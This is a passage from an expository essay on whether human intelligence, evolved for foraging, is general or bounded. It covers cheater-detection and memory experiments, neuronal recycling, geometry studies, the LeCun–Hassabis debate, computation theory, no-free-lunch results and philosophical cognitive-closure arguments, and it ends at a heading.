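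These results count against the theory that people are good at checking all permission rules. They are less of a problem for the relevance theory, since suspicious mothers may make a reader more curious about exceptions than forgetful volunteers do. But the relevance theory can explain almost any result in this way after the fact. Its best support comes from problems like Mr. Bianchi's machine, where Sperber and colleagues predicted the result beforehand.

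Van Lier, Revlin and De Neys (2013), in *Detecting Cheaters without Thinking*, tested whether detecting cheaters takes mental effort. They gave 281 psychology students one of Cosmides's problems and had some of them remember a pattern of four dots while they chose cards. Remembering the dots lowered scores on the descriptive problem but not on the social contract problem. An automatic cheater detector would explain this, but so would relevance theory, because people usually understand remarks without effort. The students had also finished reading the background story before they saw the dots.

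Cosmides and colleagues report the same pattern in every culture tested so far, including the Shiwiar, who hunt and garden in the Ecuadorian Amazon. They also report that children can detect cheats by the age of three or four. These findings suggest that people don't need schooling to detect cheats, though children everywhere also learn early about bargains and broken promises.

Language models allow a comparison with learners that have no foraging ancestors. Abe, Ozeki and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 160 card problems in *Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models*. Half used rules about what people must or must not do, such as that a nurse must wear gloves if blood is spilled. The other half used arbitrary descriptions. Every model did better on the "must" rules, by between 5 and 45 percentage points. The largest gap was for Qwen 3 14B, which solved 97.5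 percent of the "must" problems and 52.5 percent of the others.

The models learned from human writing, so they may have picked up a human habit, and the result doesn't show where people got it. The "must" rules also made more everyday sense than the descriptions. Still, a system can evidently learn to handle some kinds of rules better than others, so the same unevenness in people doesn't prove that they have a program for detecting cheats. The case for such a program has to rest on finer details, such as the difference between cheating and innocent mistakes.

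### Remembering where the food is

Tests of memory for food leave less room for argument about how people interpret a rule. In 2007 Joshua New and colleagues took 86 adults around a farmers' market in California. According to Carleton University's *to kill bias gather good data*, the participants sampled foods such as apples, fennel, almonds and honey, then returned to a central spot and pointed to where each food had been. They pointed more accurately toward foods with more calories. Women were also about 9 degrees, or roughly 27 percent, more accurate than men.

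New and his colleagues linked the sex difference to a long history of women doing most of the gathering. Krasnow (2011), who worked on the market study, cites other supporting evidence, including research in which women distinguished tastes more finely and remembered them better. But a sex difference in adults doesn't show whether women inherit the skill or acquire it through experience.

The calorie effect has appeared in other settings. In *Human spatial memory implicitly prioritizes high-calorie foods* (de Vries, Morquecho-Campos and colleagues, 2020), participants walked through a maze-like room of food samples before a surprise memory test. They remembered the locations of high-calorie foods more accurately, regardless of how much they liked the foods or how familiar the foods were, and even when they had only smelled them. *Human spatial memory is biased towards high-calorie foods*,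 an online experiment, found the same tendency in an American sample. Calories accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in accuracy after adjustment for other factors, and the result was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047).

Ancestral content seems to help here, but only modestly. People also remember where they saw low-calorie foods such as fennel and where they parked the car, so a memory system that gives priority to high-calorie food can still store the location of almost anything.

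### Reading and arithmetic in older circuits

People invented writing a little over 5,000 years ago, and until recently most people couldn't read, so a brain area for reading has had almost no chance to evolve. Yet readers of very different scripts all rely on nearly the same small patch of visual cortex, on the underside of the left hemisphere. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen explain this as *neuronal recycling*, in which learning to read retrains circuits that evolved for recognizing things like objects and faces to recognize letters. This resembles exaptation, except that it has to happen again in each person during childhood.

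The theory predicts that people can learn an invention only if some brain circuit already does something similar and is flexible enough to change. Learning should take longer when the circuit has to change more. The circuit's original biases should still affect how it does the new task, and its new use may compete with its old one.

Reading bears out several of these predictions. The visual system tends to treat mirror images as the same object, which is useful because a tiger is equally dangerous whichever way it faces. But readers have to tell b from d, and beginners often confuse them. In 2010 Dehaene and colleagues published brain scans of 63 adults, of whom 10 had never learned to read and 22 had learned only as adults. In better readers, the reading patch responded more strongly to writing and slightly less strongly to faces. Scripts also seem to have adapted to the visual system. Mark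 Changizi and colleagues reported in 2006 that the ways strokes meet in the world's writing systems, as in T and L, are about as common as the same arrangements of object edges in natural scenes.

On Dehaene's account, arithmetic reuses brain circuits for judging rough quantities, an ability many animals share. The Mundurukú, an indigenous people of the Brazilian Amazon, have number words only up to about five. In 2004 Pierre Pica, Dehaene and colleagues found that Mundurukú speakers could compare and add much larger quantities approximately, but failed at exact arithmetic with numbers above four or five. The old ability therefore gives people a start in arithmetic, but exact calculation seems to need something more, such as a practiced system of counting.

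Neuronal recycling also implies that some inventions would be unlearnable because no circuit suits them. So far, though, researchers have mainly used the theory to explain successes. A script that nobody could learn would never have caught on, so every surviving script is one that people could learn. Inventing a script that should be unlearnable according to the theory, and then trying to teach it, would be more informative.

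### Geometry with and without schooling

Dehaene, Pica, Véronique Izard and Elizabeth Spelke also tested the Mundurukú on geometry, and published the results in 2006. For each problem, participants saw six figures and had to pick the one that lacked a property the other five shared, such as parallel lines or a right angle. Mundurukú children and adults, most of whom had little or no schooling, answered about 67 percent of the problems correctly, compared with 17 percent for guessing. American children did about as well, and American adults did better. The Mundurukú found straight lines, parallels and right angles fairly easy, but did poorly at recognizing transformations such as mirror reflection.

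In 2011, the team asked Mundurukú participants about things nobody can see, such as straight lines that go on forever across a perfectly flat surface. Participants agreed that through a point not on a given line, there is just one line that never meets it. When they estimated the angles of triangles, their answers added up to about 180 degrees. People evidently learn a good deal of geometry without lessons, perhaps because foragers have to keep track of distances and directions. But proving a theorem takes much more than this, and the studies didn't test whether participants could do it.

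Mathias Sablé-Meyer, Dehaene and colleagues compared humans with baboons in 2021. Each display showed six four-sided figures, one of which had a corner out of place. The researchers used 11 shapes, from a square to a completely irregular figure, and always moved the corner by the same distance. French adults found the odd figure much more easily when the shapes were regular, with right angles, parallel sides or symmetry. So did French kindergartners and Himba adults in Namibia who had not been to school. Baboons learned to pick the odd one out, but regularity didn't help them in this way, even after extensive training. An artificial neural network for recognizing images made errors like the baboons'. The model that best matched the humans also represented exact properties such as right angles.

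The team suggested that this sensitivity to regular shapes might be uniquely human. In 2025, however, Philipp Schmidbauer, Madita Hahn and Andreas Nieder reported that two carrion crows trained on an odd-one-out task also did better with regular four-sided figures. Two birds are a small sample, but they are enough to cast doubt on the suggestion. Crows haven't developed geometry, so this sensitivity alone must not be enough to produce it.

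In 2025, Sablé-Meyer, Dehaene and colleagues published brain scans of adults and six-year-olds looking at simple shapes. Compared with other kinds of picture, the shapes produced less activity in some visual areas and more in areas that people also use for mathematics. This fits the idea that formal mathematics builds on older circuits, though the scans can't show what those circuits evolved to do.

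### A wheel that improved faster than its makers' understanding

A group may also improve an invention that none of its members understands. Boyd and colleagues argue that foragers often do not know why their tools work. Maxime Derex, Jean-François Bonnefon, Boyd and Alex Mesoudi later tested the idea in a laboratory experiment, published in 2019. People tried to make a wheel roll down a track as fast as possible. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that could slide in or out. The best arrangement depends on two principles: weights near the center make the wheel easier to turn, and a weight placed high and toward the front helps it start.

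In each of fourteen chains, five people worked on the wheel one after another. Each person had five tries and saw the previous person's last two arrangements and their speeds. Over the five generations the wheel's average speed rose by nearly a fifth. The researchers also tested each person's understanding by asking which of two wheels would roll faster, and these scores did not improve.

In another 14 chains, people could also pass on a written theory, but this did not improve understanding either. The theories usually covered only one of the two principles, and people who inherited such a theory tended to explore less and miss the other principle.

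In 2021, François Osiurak and colleagues repeated part of the experiment and found, contrary to the earlier result, that understanding increased along with speed. They concluded that reasoning about how things work does matter to technological progress, and that other people's designs are a source of ideas for that reasoning. The results may differ because the two teams measured understanding differently, since someone can grasp part of how a wheel works and still fail a particular set of questions.

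The design also made it unusually easy to improve the wheel without understanding it. The experimenters had already designed the wheel and decided which parts could move, and they reported its speed after every attempt. The participants only had to adjust four parts. The experiment shows that people can refine something they don't understand, but it doesn't show that they could have invented it without understanding it, or that they could refine a device with thousands of parts in the same way.

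Evidence from traditional tools seems to support a position between the two views. In 2021 Jacob Harris, Boyd and Brian Wood questioned Hadza hunters in Tanzania about their bows and found that the hunters understood some but not all of the mechanics.

### Learning and the choice of problems

People can often learn to do better than their first attempt suggests. Van Lier and colleagues also gave card problems to 191 Belgian secondary-school students. Students aged about 17 did better on the descriptive problem than those aged about 15, but the two groups did equally well on the social contract problem. Age and schooling may gradually improve performance on problems that don't come naturally. People can learn far more than their ancestors needed to know, but some of it takes much more work. Reading, for example, takes children years of practice, although they learn to talk without lessons.

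No experiment can measure what fraction of all possible problems people could learn to solve. There are infinitely many possible problems and no agreed way to decide how often each kind should appear in a fair sample. Experimenters also need to know the right answers to score the results, so they nearly always choose problems that somebody has already solved. They can compare rules about vowels with rules about cassava root, or squares with irregular shapes. They would need some other kind of evidence to find a problem that no human could ever solve.

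## Arguments from computation: can a finite mind be universal?

The theory of computation covers more problems than any experiment can, because its theorems apply to infinitely many, including ones nobody has solved. In December 2025, two leading AI researchers used it to draw opposite conclusions about human intelligence.

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, had argued for some time that human intelligence is not general. Currin's *Meta's Yann LeCun Asks How AIs will Match — and Exceed — Human-level Intelligence* (2024) reports a lecture in which he called humans "highly specialized" and added that we can consider only the problems we can imagine. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes him as saying on a podcast the following year, "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion." On this view,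 people seem general to themselves because they never notice the problems they can't conceive of. LeCun's example of a human weakness was chess, which people play worse than machines because they lack the speed and memory to explore the tree of possible moves.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialize to some degree in whatever it is learning. But he argued that its architecture can still be general, meaning it could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. He described human brains as approximate Turing machines, and found it amazing that brains evolved for hunting and gathering had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747.

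Two months later, LeCun and three colleagues answered in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026). They argue that people define generality by what humans can do, so it is unsurprising that they find humans to be general. They say that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since it isn't particularly hard to write a program that plays much better. They doubt that brains are even approximately Turing-complete, meaning able to run any program. Even if brains are, they argue, limits on memory, time and attention leave people able to handle "only a tiny sliver of possible problems".

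The chess example is weaker than it looks, because Carlsen's losses to computers show that people are slow at chess, but not that it is beyond their abilities. Goldfeder and colleagues' other example, echolocation, has a similar problem, because some blind people learn to judge distances from the echoes of tongue clicks, though less precisely than bats. LeCun's remark about imagination is true by definition, so it can't show that there are problems beyond our imagination. The claims about Turing machines and the tiny sliver are more substantial.

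### Turing machines and people with pencils

When Alan Turing published his theory of computation in 1936, a computer was a person who did arithmetic by rule, and businesses and governments employed thousands of them. Turing asked what such a person needs to do this work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, he assumed that human computers can recognize only a limited number of kinds of symbol, take in only a limited part of the page at once, and be in only a limited number of states of mind.

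A *Turing machine* is an imaginary device that works within the same limits. It has a finite list of rules and an endless paper tape divided into squares. At each step it reads one square, and its rules determine what it writes there, which way it moves and what state it enters next. For example, a very small machine can add one to a binary number. It starts at the right-hand digit and moves left, changing each 1 to 0, until it reaches a 0 or a blank square, where it writes 1 and stops. Given 1011 (eleven), it produces 1100 (twelve).

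Turing also described a *universal* machine, which can read the rules of any other Turing machine from its tape and produce whatever that machine would. This is why one laptop can run a chess program, a spreadsheet and a weather model.

The Church-Turing thesis holds that a Turing machine can carry out anything a person can work out by following exact rules. Claims about the power of human minds depend on the converse, that a person can carry out anything a Turing machine can. The converse is easier to establish, because a program is a list of instructions, and following it takes no "insight, intuition, or ingenuity" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Anyone who can read symbols and follow rules can therefore run any program, given unlimited paper, time and patience.

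A person working from memory alone would lose track of whether the brackets match in a long enough formula. With paper, they could keep track until the paper ran out. But even with unlimited paper, a universal computer can't solve every problem. Turing proved that no program can determine, for every formula in a standard system of logic, whether the formula is provable, so a person who only follows programs can't either.

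### Deutsch's universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch, who founded the theory of quantum computing, makes a much stronger claim than Turing's. He thinks people are *universal explainers*, able in principle to understand anything that can be understood. In Patel's podcast interview *David Deutsch*, he divides the argument into hardware and software. On hardware, he argues that brains are Turing-complete, so they differ from other computers only in speed and memory, which people can increase with technology. Deutsch (2019) writes in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* that human brains "can think anything that AGIs can", where an AGI is an artificial general intelligence.

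The software half is about whether there are concepts people could never grasp. The astronomer Martin Rees suspects there are, and that some aliens might understand things as far beyond us as quantum mechanics is beyond apes. Deutsch replies that even if understanding something required a special piece of brain, that piece would still be a kind of computer. It would affect the rest of the brain only through electrical and chemical signals. An artificial device could compute those signals and give a person the missing ability.

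Deutsch also has an explanation of how a brain could become so powerful without being selected for it. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, he describes a *jump to universality*, in which a modest change to a system suddenly gives it unlimited range. Fourmilab's 2011 review of the book gives several examples. An alphabet can spell words that nobody has yet spoken. Roman numerals need new symbols as numbers grow, but a system like ours, where a digit's position affects its value, needs only ten symbols to write every whole number. Whoever first wrote numbers this way may only have wanted to keep accounts. Deutsch thinks the human mind made a similar jump.

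Deutsch thinks selection favored the ability to copy complicated skills, such as making fire. Technology hardly changed for hundreds of thousands of years, so he concludes that human ancestors can't have benefited much from being able to innovate. In his view, a learner copying a skill has to guess what each action is for, and the same ability to guess and correct explanations later made science possible. This is an alternative to theories that intelligence evolved for outwitting prey or attracting mates. But Deutsch goes too far when he says that nobody can copy new and complex behavior without understanding its parts. The Fijian women copy useful food taboos without agreeing on what they are for.

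The jump to universality is hard to assess because each known example is universal only for one purpose. Ten digits are enough to write every whole number, but they can't express a half or minus one without further notation. The computable functions have an exact definition, and Turing could prove that his machine computes all of them. Nobody has given a comparable definition of "every explanation", so nobody can check whether a human mind covers them all.

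Running a program is also different from explaining something. A clerk who ran a chess program by hand, with code numbers in place of the pieces and squares, could produce excellent moves without knowing that the numbers had anything to do with a game. Someone else would have had to write the program. Universality guarantees that the clerk can follow the instructions, but not that the clerk could have invented them or could come to understand them.

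With unlimited time, the clerk could even find a program by routine, as long as they could recognize a correct answer. They could try every possible program in order of length, running each for a few steps before returning to the earlier ones, to avoid getting stuck on one that never stops. But there are about 10<sup>30</sup> programs of 100 binary digits, and testing a million of them every second would take about 40 quadrillion years. Understanding is harder to reduce to a routine, because there is no similar test for it.

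Deutsch would agree that obeying instructions is different from thinking. He says that a true thinker chooses its own goals, and that nobody can prove in advance what it will never think. That describes an open-ended mind quite well, but it doesn't show that people can think everything, because a mind might be unpredictable and still never arrive at certain ideas.

In the interview, Dwarkesh Patel objects that people differ in ability. Between 21 and 24 percent of Americans in one survey had the lowest level of literacy, and couldn't reliably find the expiry date on a driver's license. Patel asks whether they could explain quantum computing. Deutsch says they could, unless they have serious brain defects. He thinks the rest lack the right mental software, like an English speaker who has never bothered to learn Mandarin. Patel replies that identical twins raised in different families have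 very similar IQ scores, with a correlation of about 0.8, which suggests the differences are partly in the hardware. Deutsch answers that parents may respond, without realizing it, to some unidentified trait that twins share. This is possible, but he offers no evidence for it.

Deutsch also says in the interview that an ape could probably have a fully human intellect if someone could rewire its neurons to hold the program. If so, ape hardware is universal too, and hardware can't explain why people do physics and apes don't. The explanation would have to be in the software, which nobody knows how to describe.

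### The cost of running a program by hand

The hardware half also leaves out how long a computation takes. A strong chess program can examine millions of positions a second. If it examined ten million a second, a person examining one a second would need about 116 days without a break to match one second of its work. If the program spent ten seconds on each of 40 moves, the person would need about 127 years to play the same game. The person would need longer still, because evaluating each position takes a great deal of arithmetic.

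A good method can matter far more than a fast machine, and universality doesn't supply good methods. Deutsch mentions the traveling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, and accepts that many versions of it would take longer than the age of the universe to solve. Thirty cities allow about 4 × 10<sup>30</sup> round trips, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need roughly ten thousand times the present age of the universe to check them all. But mathematicians have found much better methods that let a computer solve a typical problem of this size in seconds.

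Deutsch answers the problem of limited computing resources by saying that people can use the faster computer themselves. This is reasonable as a claim about what people and their machines can achieve together, but less convincing as a claim about what the person understands, since someone who reads a chess program's move off a screen may have no idea why it is good.

### No free lunch

Hassabis and LeCun both refer to the *no-free-lunch theorem*, a family of results from the 1990s about what any learner can achieve. As a small example, suppose that a forager finds a red berry and a blue berry, each either safe or poisonous, which makes four possibilities. The forager learns whether the red berry is safe and has to guess about the blue one. The table shows how well three rules for guessing would do.

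| Red berry | Blue berry | Guess the same as red | Guess the opposite of red | Always guess safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| safe | safe | right | wrong | right |
| safe | poisonous | wrong | right | wrong |
| poisonous | safe | wrong | right | right |
| poisonous | poisonous | right | wrong | wrong |

Every possible rule is right in two of the four cases. Once the forager knows whether the red berry is safe, the blue berry could still be either safe or poisonous, so any guess will be right in one of the two remaining cases and wrong in the other.

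*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a larger example, using functions that turn each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in that range. Suppose someone has seen that 4 gives 4, 8 gives 8 and 11 gives 11. There are 19<sup>16</sup> functions that fit these observations, and exactly one nineteenth of them give each possible answer for 0. Most people would expect 0 to give 0, but a cubic formula that also fits gives 9. In general, if there are *n* inputs and *k* possible outputs, and a learner has seen *m* of the inputs, then *k*<sup>*n*−*m*</sup> functions still fit. For each unseen input, equal numbers of these functions give each possible output.

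Evolution may not have taught our ancestors which guesses work, because selection can remove the creatures that fail without making the others any better at new problems. Ebtekar and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary population in which each creature computes one of these functions. Each day the creatures are tested on one number, and a creature survives only if its function returns that number unchanged. After tests on 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors get those three right. But if the original population contained every possible function in equal numbers, only one survivor in nineteen will pass a test on a new number.

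Real organisms never started from such an even mixture. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that molecules can form simple computing devices, so simple functions would have been more common from the beginning. Survivors would then tend to do well on new tests if the right answers also followed a simple rule. So evolution can produce a mind that handles new problems, but only if they resemble old ones in some way. Foragers' descendants succeeded at physics partly because physics has patterns that such a mind could find.

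Goldfeder and colleagues take the theorem to rule out general intelligence in any strong sense, since no single learning method is best for every problem. They add that a system that spread a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks would have none for each task. Tooby's iron law of intelligence is a similar idea. But a learner doesn't have to prepare for every task beforehand. Someone who takes up plumbing has to spend time learning plumbing, but not the infinitely many trades they never enter.

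### Counting problems

The claim about a tiny sliver comes from counting. Suppose a forager sorts mushrooms by ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether the cap is red and whether the stem has a ring. There are 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, possible kinds of mushroom. Each may be edible or not, so there are 2<sup>1024</sup> possible ways for edibility to depend on the ten answers. This is about 1.8 × 10<sup>308</sup>, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. No forager could consider them all. Even someone who had tried 1,023 kinds would still have two possibilities left, because the last kind could be edible or not.

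A person can still learn any one of these functions, because its 1,024 answers fit on a few sheets of paper. The argument becomes more serious as the number of questions grows. With 100 questions, the list would need about 10<sup>30</sup> lines, too many to write down or store in any computer. Most functions of 100 questions have no description much shorter than the list, so nearly all of them are impossible to learn.

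These functions are out of reach for every other finite system as well. A computer the size of the Earth could handle only a tiny fraction of them. The counting argument therefore gives no reason to think that a mind without our foraging history would escape the limit, and if the limit makes people specialized, it makes every finite system specialized.

### A world with patterns

Most researchers who reject the pessimistic reading of the theorem object that it averages over every possible function with equal weight, as the berry table does with its four possibilities. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls equal weighting absurd for any real situation, because the world is full of structure that a learner can use.

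Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, make the objection precise using *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that produces some data. If edibility depends only on whether the cap is red, a very short program can produce the whole list of 1,024 answers. Most lists can't be shortened this way. If someone fills in a list of *n* binary digits by tossing a coin, the chance that some program at least *k* digits shorter than the list produces it is at most 2<sup>1−*k*</sup>. For a saving of 20 digits, that is less than one in half a million.

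Nearly all the problems in the average are therefore like predicting coin tosses. Every learner gets about half of them right, and a forager loses almost nothing by being bad at them because they hardly ever come up. Goldblum and colleagues compressed the labels of real datasets far more than anyone could compress random labels, which showed that real datasets are very different from these problems.

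They also tested whether a learner designed for one kind of problem could handle another. They converted tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into images and trained image-recognition networks on them. The tables had no spatial structure, but the networks still learned from them, and mathematical bounds on their error explained most of their performance. This resembles Pinker's idea that people reuse ways of thinking about space for abstract subjects. A preference for simple patterns seems to carry over from one subject to another, even when the learner was designed for only one of them.

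The evidence is encouraging but biased. People collected all these datasets because they wanted to predict something and thought the data might help, so problems whose patterns humans can't see would be less likely to be included. There is also no neutral measure of simplicity, since a program that is short in one language may be long in another. Ebtekar and colleagues respond by measuring simplicity relative to the information a learner already has. To reproduce Hamlet, somebody who has memorized the play needs only the words "Text of Hamlet", while someone who has never heard of it needs the whole text. Evolved brains similarly begin with information about objects, animals and other people. This makes some problems easy for them, but it may make others very hard, even if those are equally simple from another starting point.

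### A score for universal intelligence

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter turned the preference for simplicity into a definition of intelligence. Their formula in *Universal Intelligence* (2007) is

Υ(π) = Σ<sub>μ∈E</sub> 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> V<sub>μ</sub><sup>π</sup>

Here π is the agent, which could be a person, an animal or a machine. E is the set of all computable environments with limited rewards, and μ is one of them. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity. The agent's intelligence, Υ, is the weighted sum of its expected rewards across all the environments in E.

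An environment's weight halves with every extra binary digit in its shortest description. Suppose there were only three environments, with shortest descriptions of one, two and three digits. Their weights would be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. An agent that earned the full reward of 1 in the simplest environment and nothing elsewhere would score 0.5, while an agent that earned nothing in the simplest and the full reward in the other two would score 0.375. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) explains that some such weighting is unavoidable, because there are infinitely many environments and an average cannot give them all equal weight.

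Legg and Hutter's definition shows how a mind can have very high general intelligence and still fail in most environments, but it doesn't show how people compare with the maximum. No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in every case, so nobody can work out an exact score. The weight given to each environment also depends on the choice of programming language. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that this choice can make an agent's score depend almost entirely on any one environment. If the shortest program in the chosen language described a savanna with game and berries, a good forager would score close to the maximum.

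Hassabis was right that Legg and Hutter's measure differs from what he meant by general intelligence. They measure how well an agent performs across environments, while he was talking about what an agent could learn with unlimited resources. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people have neither ability.

### Learning from examples and following instructions

If Hassabis meant that people could learn anything computable from examples alone, Goldfeder and colleagues have the stronger argument. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (2020) considers learners that try to find the pattern in a sequence of 0s and 1s, and concludes that each fails on some sequences that others can master. This result doesn't depend on averaging over coin tosses.

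An example shows why. Suppose a learner first guesses 0 and after that always expects the last digit to repeat. We can build a sequence that defeats it by writing the opposite of each guess. The learner guesses 0, so the first digit is 1. It then guesses 1, so the second digit is 0. The sequence simply alternates between 1 and 0, yet this learner gets every digit wrong. A better learner would notice the alternation, but the same method produces a more complicated sequence that defeats it too. The method works against any learner whose guesses a program could calculate, and the resulting sequence is always computable. If a human brain's guesses are computable, then some computable sequence would fool it every time, even if the person had unlimited paper and time.

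This is less of a handicap than it sounds, because the sequence would depend on the exact workings of one person's brain, so nobody is likely to run into it by accident. Someone given a program for the sequence could also write it out by following the instructions. An ideal method called *Solomonoff induction* does nearly as well in the long run as any computable learner. It considers every possible program that fits the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. But Ebtekar and colleagues note that no computer can carry it out exactly, so neither can a person with a pencil.

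In principle, then, people are universal at following instructions, since a person who never tires, makes no mistakes and has unlimited paper can carry out any computation. But even in principle, people couldn't learn every computable pattern just by studying examples. Deutsch's claim that they could understand everything needs a theory of understanding that nobody has yet provided.

Even the defensible version of the argument shows little about what people can do in the time they have. A home computer from the 1970s would be universal in the same sense if it had unlimited storage. It could then run any program that exists today, including the strongest chess programs, but it would probably take longer than a human lifetime to make a move.

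## Philosophical arguments that an evolved mind must have limits

Several philosophers think some problems require ideas that people could never form, even with unlimited time and paper. They argue that the mind has limits because evolution gave it a particular structure, as it did the rest of the body. A rat will never do algebra, and they see no reason why people should be able to understand everything.

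The philosopher Colin McGinn coined the term *cognitive closure* in *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989). By his definition, a mind is closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can never extend to a grasp of it. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, specify that the obstacle must be in the mind and not in the world. Our inability to see past the edge of the visible universe doesn't count, for example, because no alien could see past it either. The limit must also hold in principle, so truths that people just never happen to discover don't count. By this standard, the problem that Turing proved no program can solve isn't an example of human closure, because no mind that works by following a program could solve it.

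### Three versions of the argument

Jerry Fodor gave the most general version in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). He argued that any theory of the mind must give it some built-in structure, because things without any, such as bricks, don't learn or have beliefs. He found it hard to see how a mind could have such a structure without this restricting what it can believe, and he called a mind with important restrictions *epistemically bounded*. Vlerick (2014), in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, sets out the argument in steps, which come to this:

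1. Human minds have built-in structure.
2. A mind with built-in structure can't form every possible thought.
3. A mind that can't form every possible thought can't know certain important truths.
4. So there are important truths that human minds can't know.

These steps don't depend on foraging, or even on evolution, so if the argument works, it applies to every mind, including a designed one. Fodor also believed that all basic concepts are innate and that people form new ones only by combining them. If so, people may lack the concepts that true science needs. Vlerick finds Fodor's view of concepts implausible because it implies that Aristotle was born with everything he needed to think about protons.

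Arguing from biology, the linguist Noam Chomsky divides unanswered questions into *problems*, which people can solve in principle, and *mysteries*, which they can't. How heredity works was a problem before the discovery of DNA's structure, but never a mystery. His model for these limits is language. He thinks children can learn a grammar from limited evidence because they are born with principles that rule out most possible grammars. They would therefore be unable to pick up a language that violated those principles. He supposes that a "science-forming faculty" similarly narrows the range of theories people consider, which makes science possible but may also exclude some true theories.

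Chomsky (2014), in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, considers it a truism that the human mind has limits. What enables people to grow arms and legs also prevents them from growing wings, and he expects that what enables some kinds of thought likewise prevents others. Rats can learn complicated mazes, but no amount of training will teach one to turn right at every prime number, because it lacks the concept. In *Noam Chomsky and Andrea Moro on the Limits of Our Comprehension*, a published conversation, he gives voluntary action as a possible example for people, saying it "could be" a permanent mystery. He cites two scientists who study movement and say, fancifully, that they are coming to understand the puppet and its strings but know nothing about the puppeteer.

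Rats can't learn a maze whose solution depends on prime numbers, however much they are trained, so a mind can have limits that training doesn't remove. All other animals seem to have such limits, and it would be surprising if humans had none. But the comparison with rats gives no way to tell which unsolved questions are beyond human minds. Chomsky hopes that experiments might make the boundary clearer.

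McGinn is bolder, because he names a particular mystery, how the brain produces consciousness. He is sure that some property of the brain, which he calls P, explains this, and that P is as natural as anything else in biology. But he thinks people can never discover what P is. Introspection shows people their experiences but not how these depend on the brain, and he argues that examining the brain from outside won't reveal P either. He also argues that someone who had the full theory would understand how a bat's brain produces the experience of echolocation, and so would know what that experience is like. He assumes that people can't know this, so he concludes that they can't have the theory.

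The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1991) criticizes McGinn's argument in *The Brain and its Boundaries*. He counts seven uses of "seem" in two crucial pages, each introducing a claim that a cognitive scientist would challenge. McGinn had written that an explanation of consciousness would need a new level of description, neither about experience nor about the physical brain. Dennett replies that cognitive science already has one, because it describes the mind as software. McGinn had not shown that such descriptions can't explain consciousness, though researchers still disagree about whether they can.

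McGinn later proposed that people understand things by dividing them into simple parts and finding the laws by which the parts combine. Consciousness might be beyond human understanding, he suggested, because it isn't a combination of brain parts. Pinker was sympathetic to this idea in 1997, although he has since argued that reasoning evolved for hunting and gathering can extend to science. Vlerick objects that people also think in other ways. Epidemiology and climate science, for instance, rely heavily on statistics and don't seem to fit McGinn's pattern.

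A more recent essay, McGinn's *Cognitive Closure Generalized*, extends the idea to ten kinds of limit, including limits on memory, attention and the length of sentences people can follow. McGinn proposes a law that every organism is built to know some things and not others. He sees no reason to accept Chomsky's explanation of the limits, that being good at one thing makes a mind bad at another. He thinks the better explanation is that evolution doesn't favor abilities that use resources without bringing any benefit.

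This makes the argument broader but weaker. A notebook can make up for a poor memory, so a poor memory is a much less serious limit than a missing concept. The explanation from cost also relies on Wallace's rule that selection gives animals only what they need. In a footnote, McGinn allows that people know many things that don't help them survive, as by-products of faculties that do. He says that other areas of knowledge are closed because they are not such by-products, but that each area has to be considered separately, so the rule doesn't show where the limits are.

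### The stomach comparison

Vlerick illustrates the idea behind these arguments by comparing the mind to the stomach. The human stomach evolved for a certain kind of diet, so nobody expects it to digest everything, and the mind might likewise be unable to understand everything. The comparison is right to the extent that an organ's success at the tasks it evolved for doesn't guarantee success at new ones.

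But the comparison with digestion leaves out how people prepare food. People can't live on grass, because they make no enzyme that breaks down cellulose, but they can live partly on milk from cows that eat grass. Bitter cassava is poisonous raw, and people make it safe by soaking and cooking it. Scientific instruments do something similar for the senses. Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, describe X-ray film and Geiger counters as turning physical phenomena into a form "digestible by our human senses". The comparison still allows for limits, because no preparation can make something like gravel nourishing.

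The comparison between the mind and the stomach fails in two other ways. A stomach has to process the food itself, while a mind only has to represent its subject, so people can think about cyanide without swallowing it. The evidence also differs. Biologists know why people can't digest grass because they have identified both the cellulose and the missing enzyme. To show in the same way that a truth is beyond the human mind, someone would have to identify both the truth and the missing ability.

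### Different ways to represent the same thing

Vlerick accepts that people can't form every possible thought, but he denies that this must put any truths out of reach. He imagines one creature that locates a point by its distance along two axes, and another that divides space into frames and keeps dividing those into smaller frames. The second creature may be unable to think in the first one's way, but it can pick out the same point just as precisely. Similarly, a bat and a frog can locate the same fly, the bat by echo and the frog by sight.

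Deutsch thinks people can understand anything that can be understood. Chomsky objects that infinite is not the same as limitless, since English has infinitely many sentences but doesn't include Greek. He is right, but English speakers can report most of what Greek speakers say. A mind might likewise lack some ways of thinking without missing any facts.

Vlerick's examples show that step 3 of Fodor's argument doesn't follow from step 2. But in all of them, both creatures succeed. A creature with a flat map, which recorded only how far north and east things were, could never represent which of two flies was higher if one was directly above the other. Nobody knows whether human thought is more like the flat map or the system of frames, which can locate any point.

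### Minds with tools

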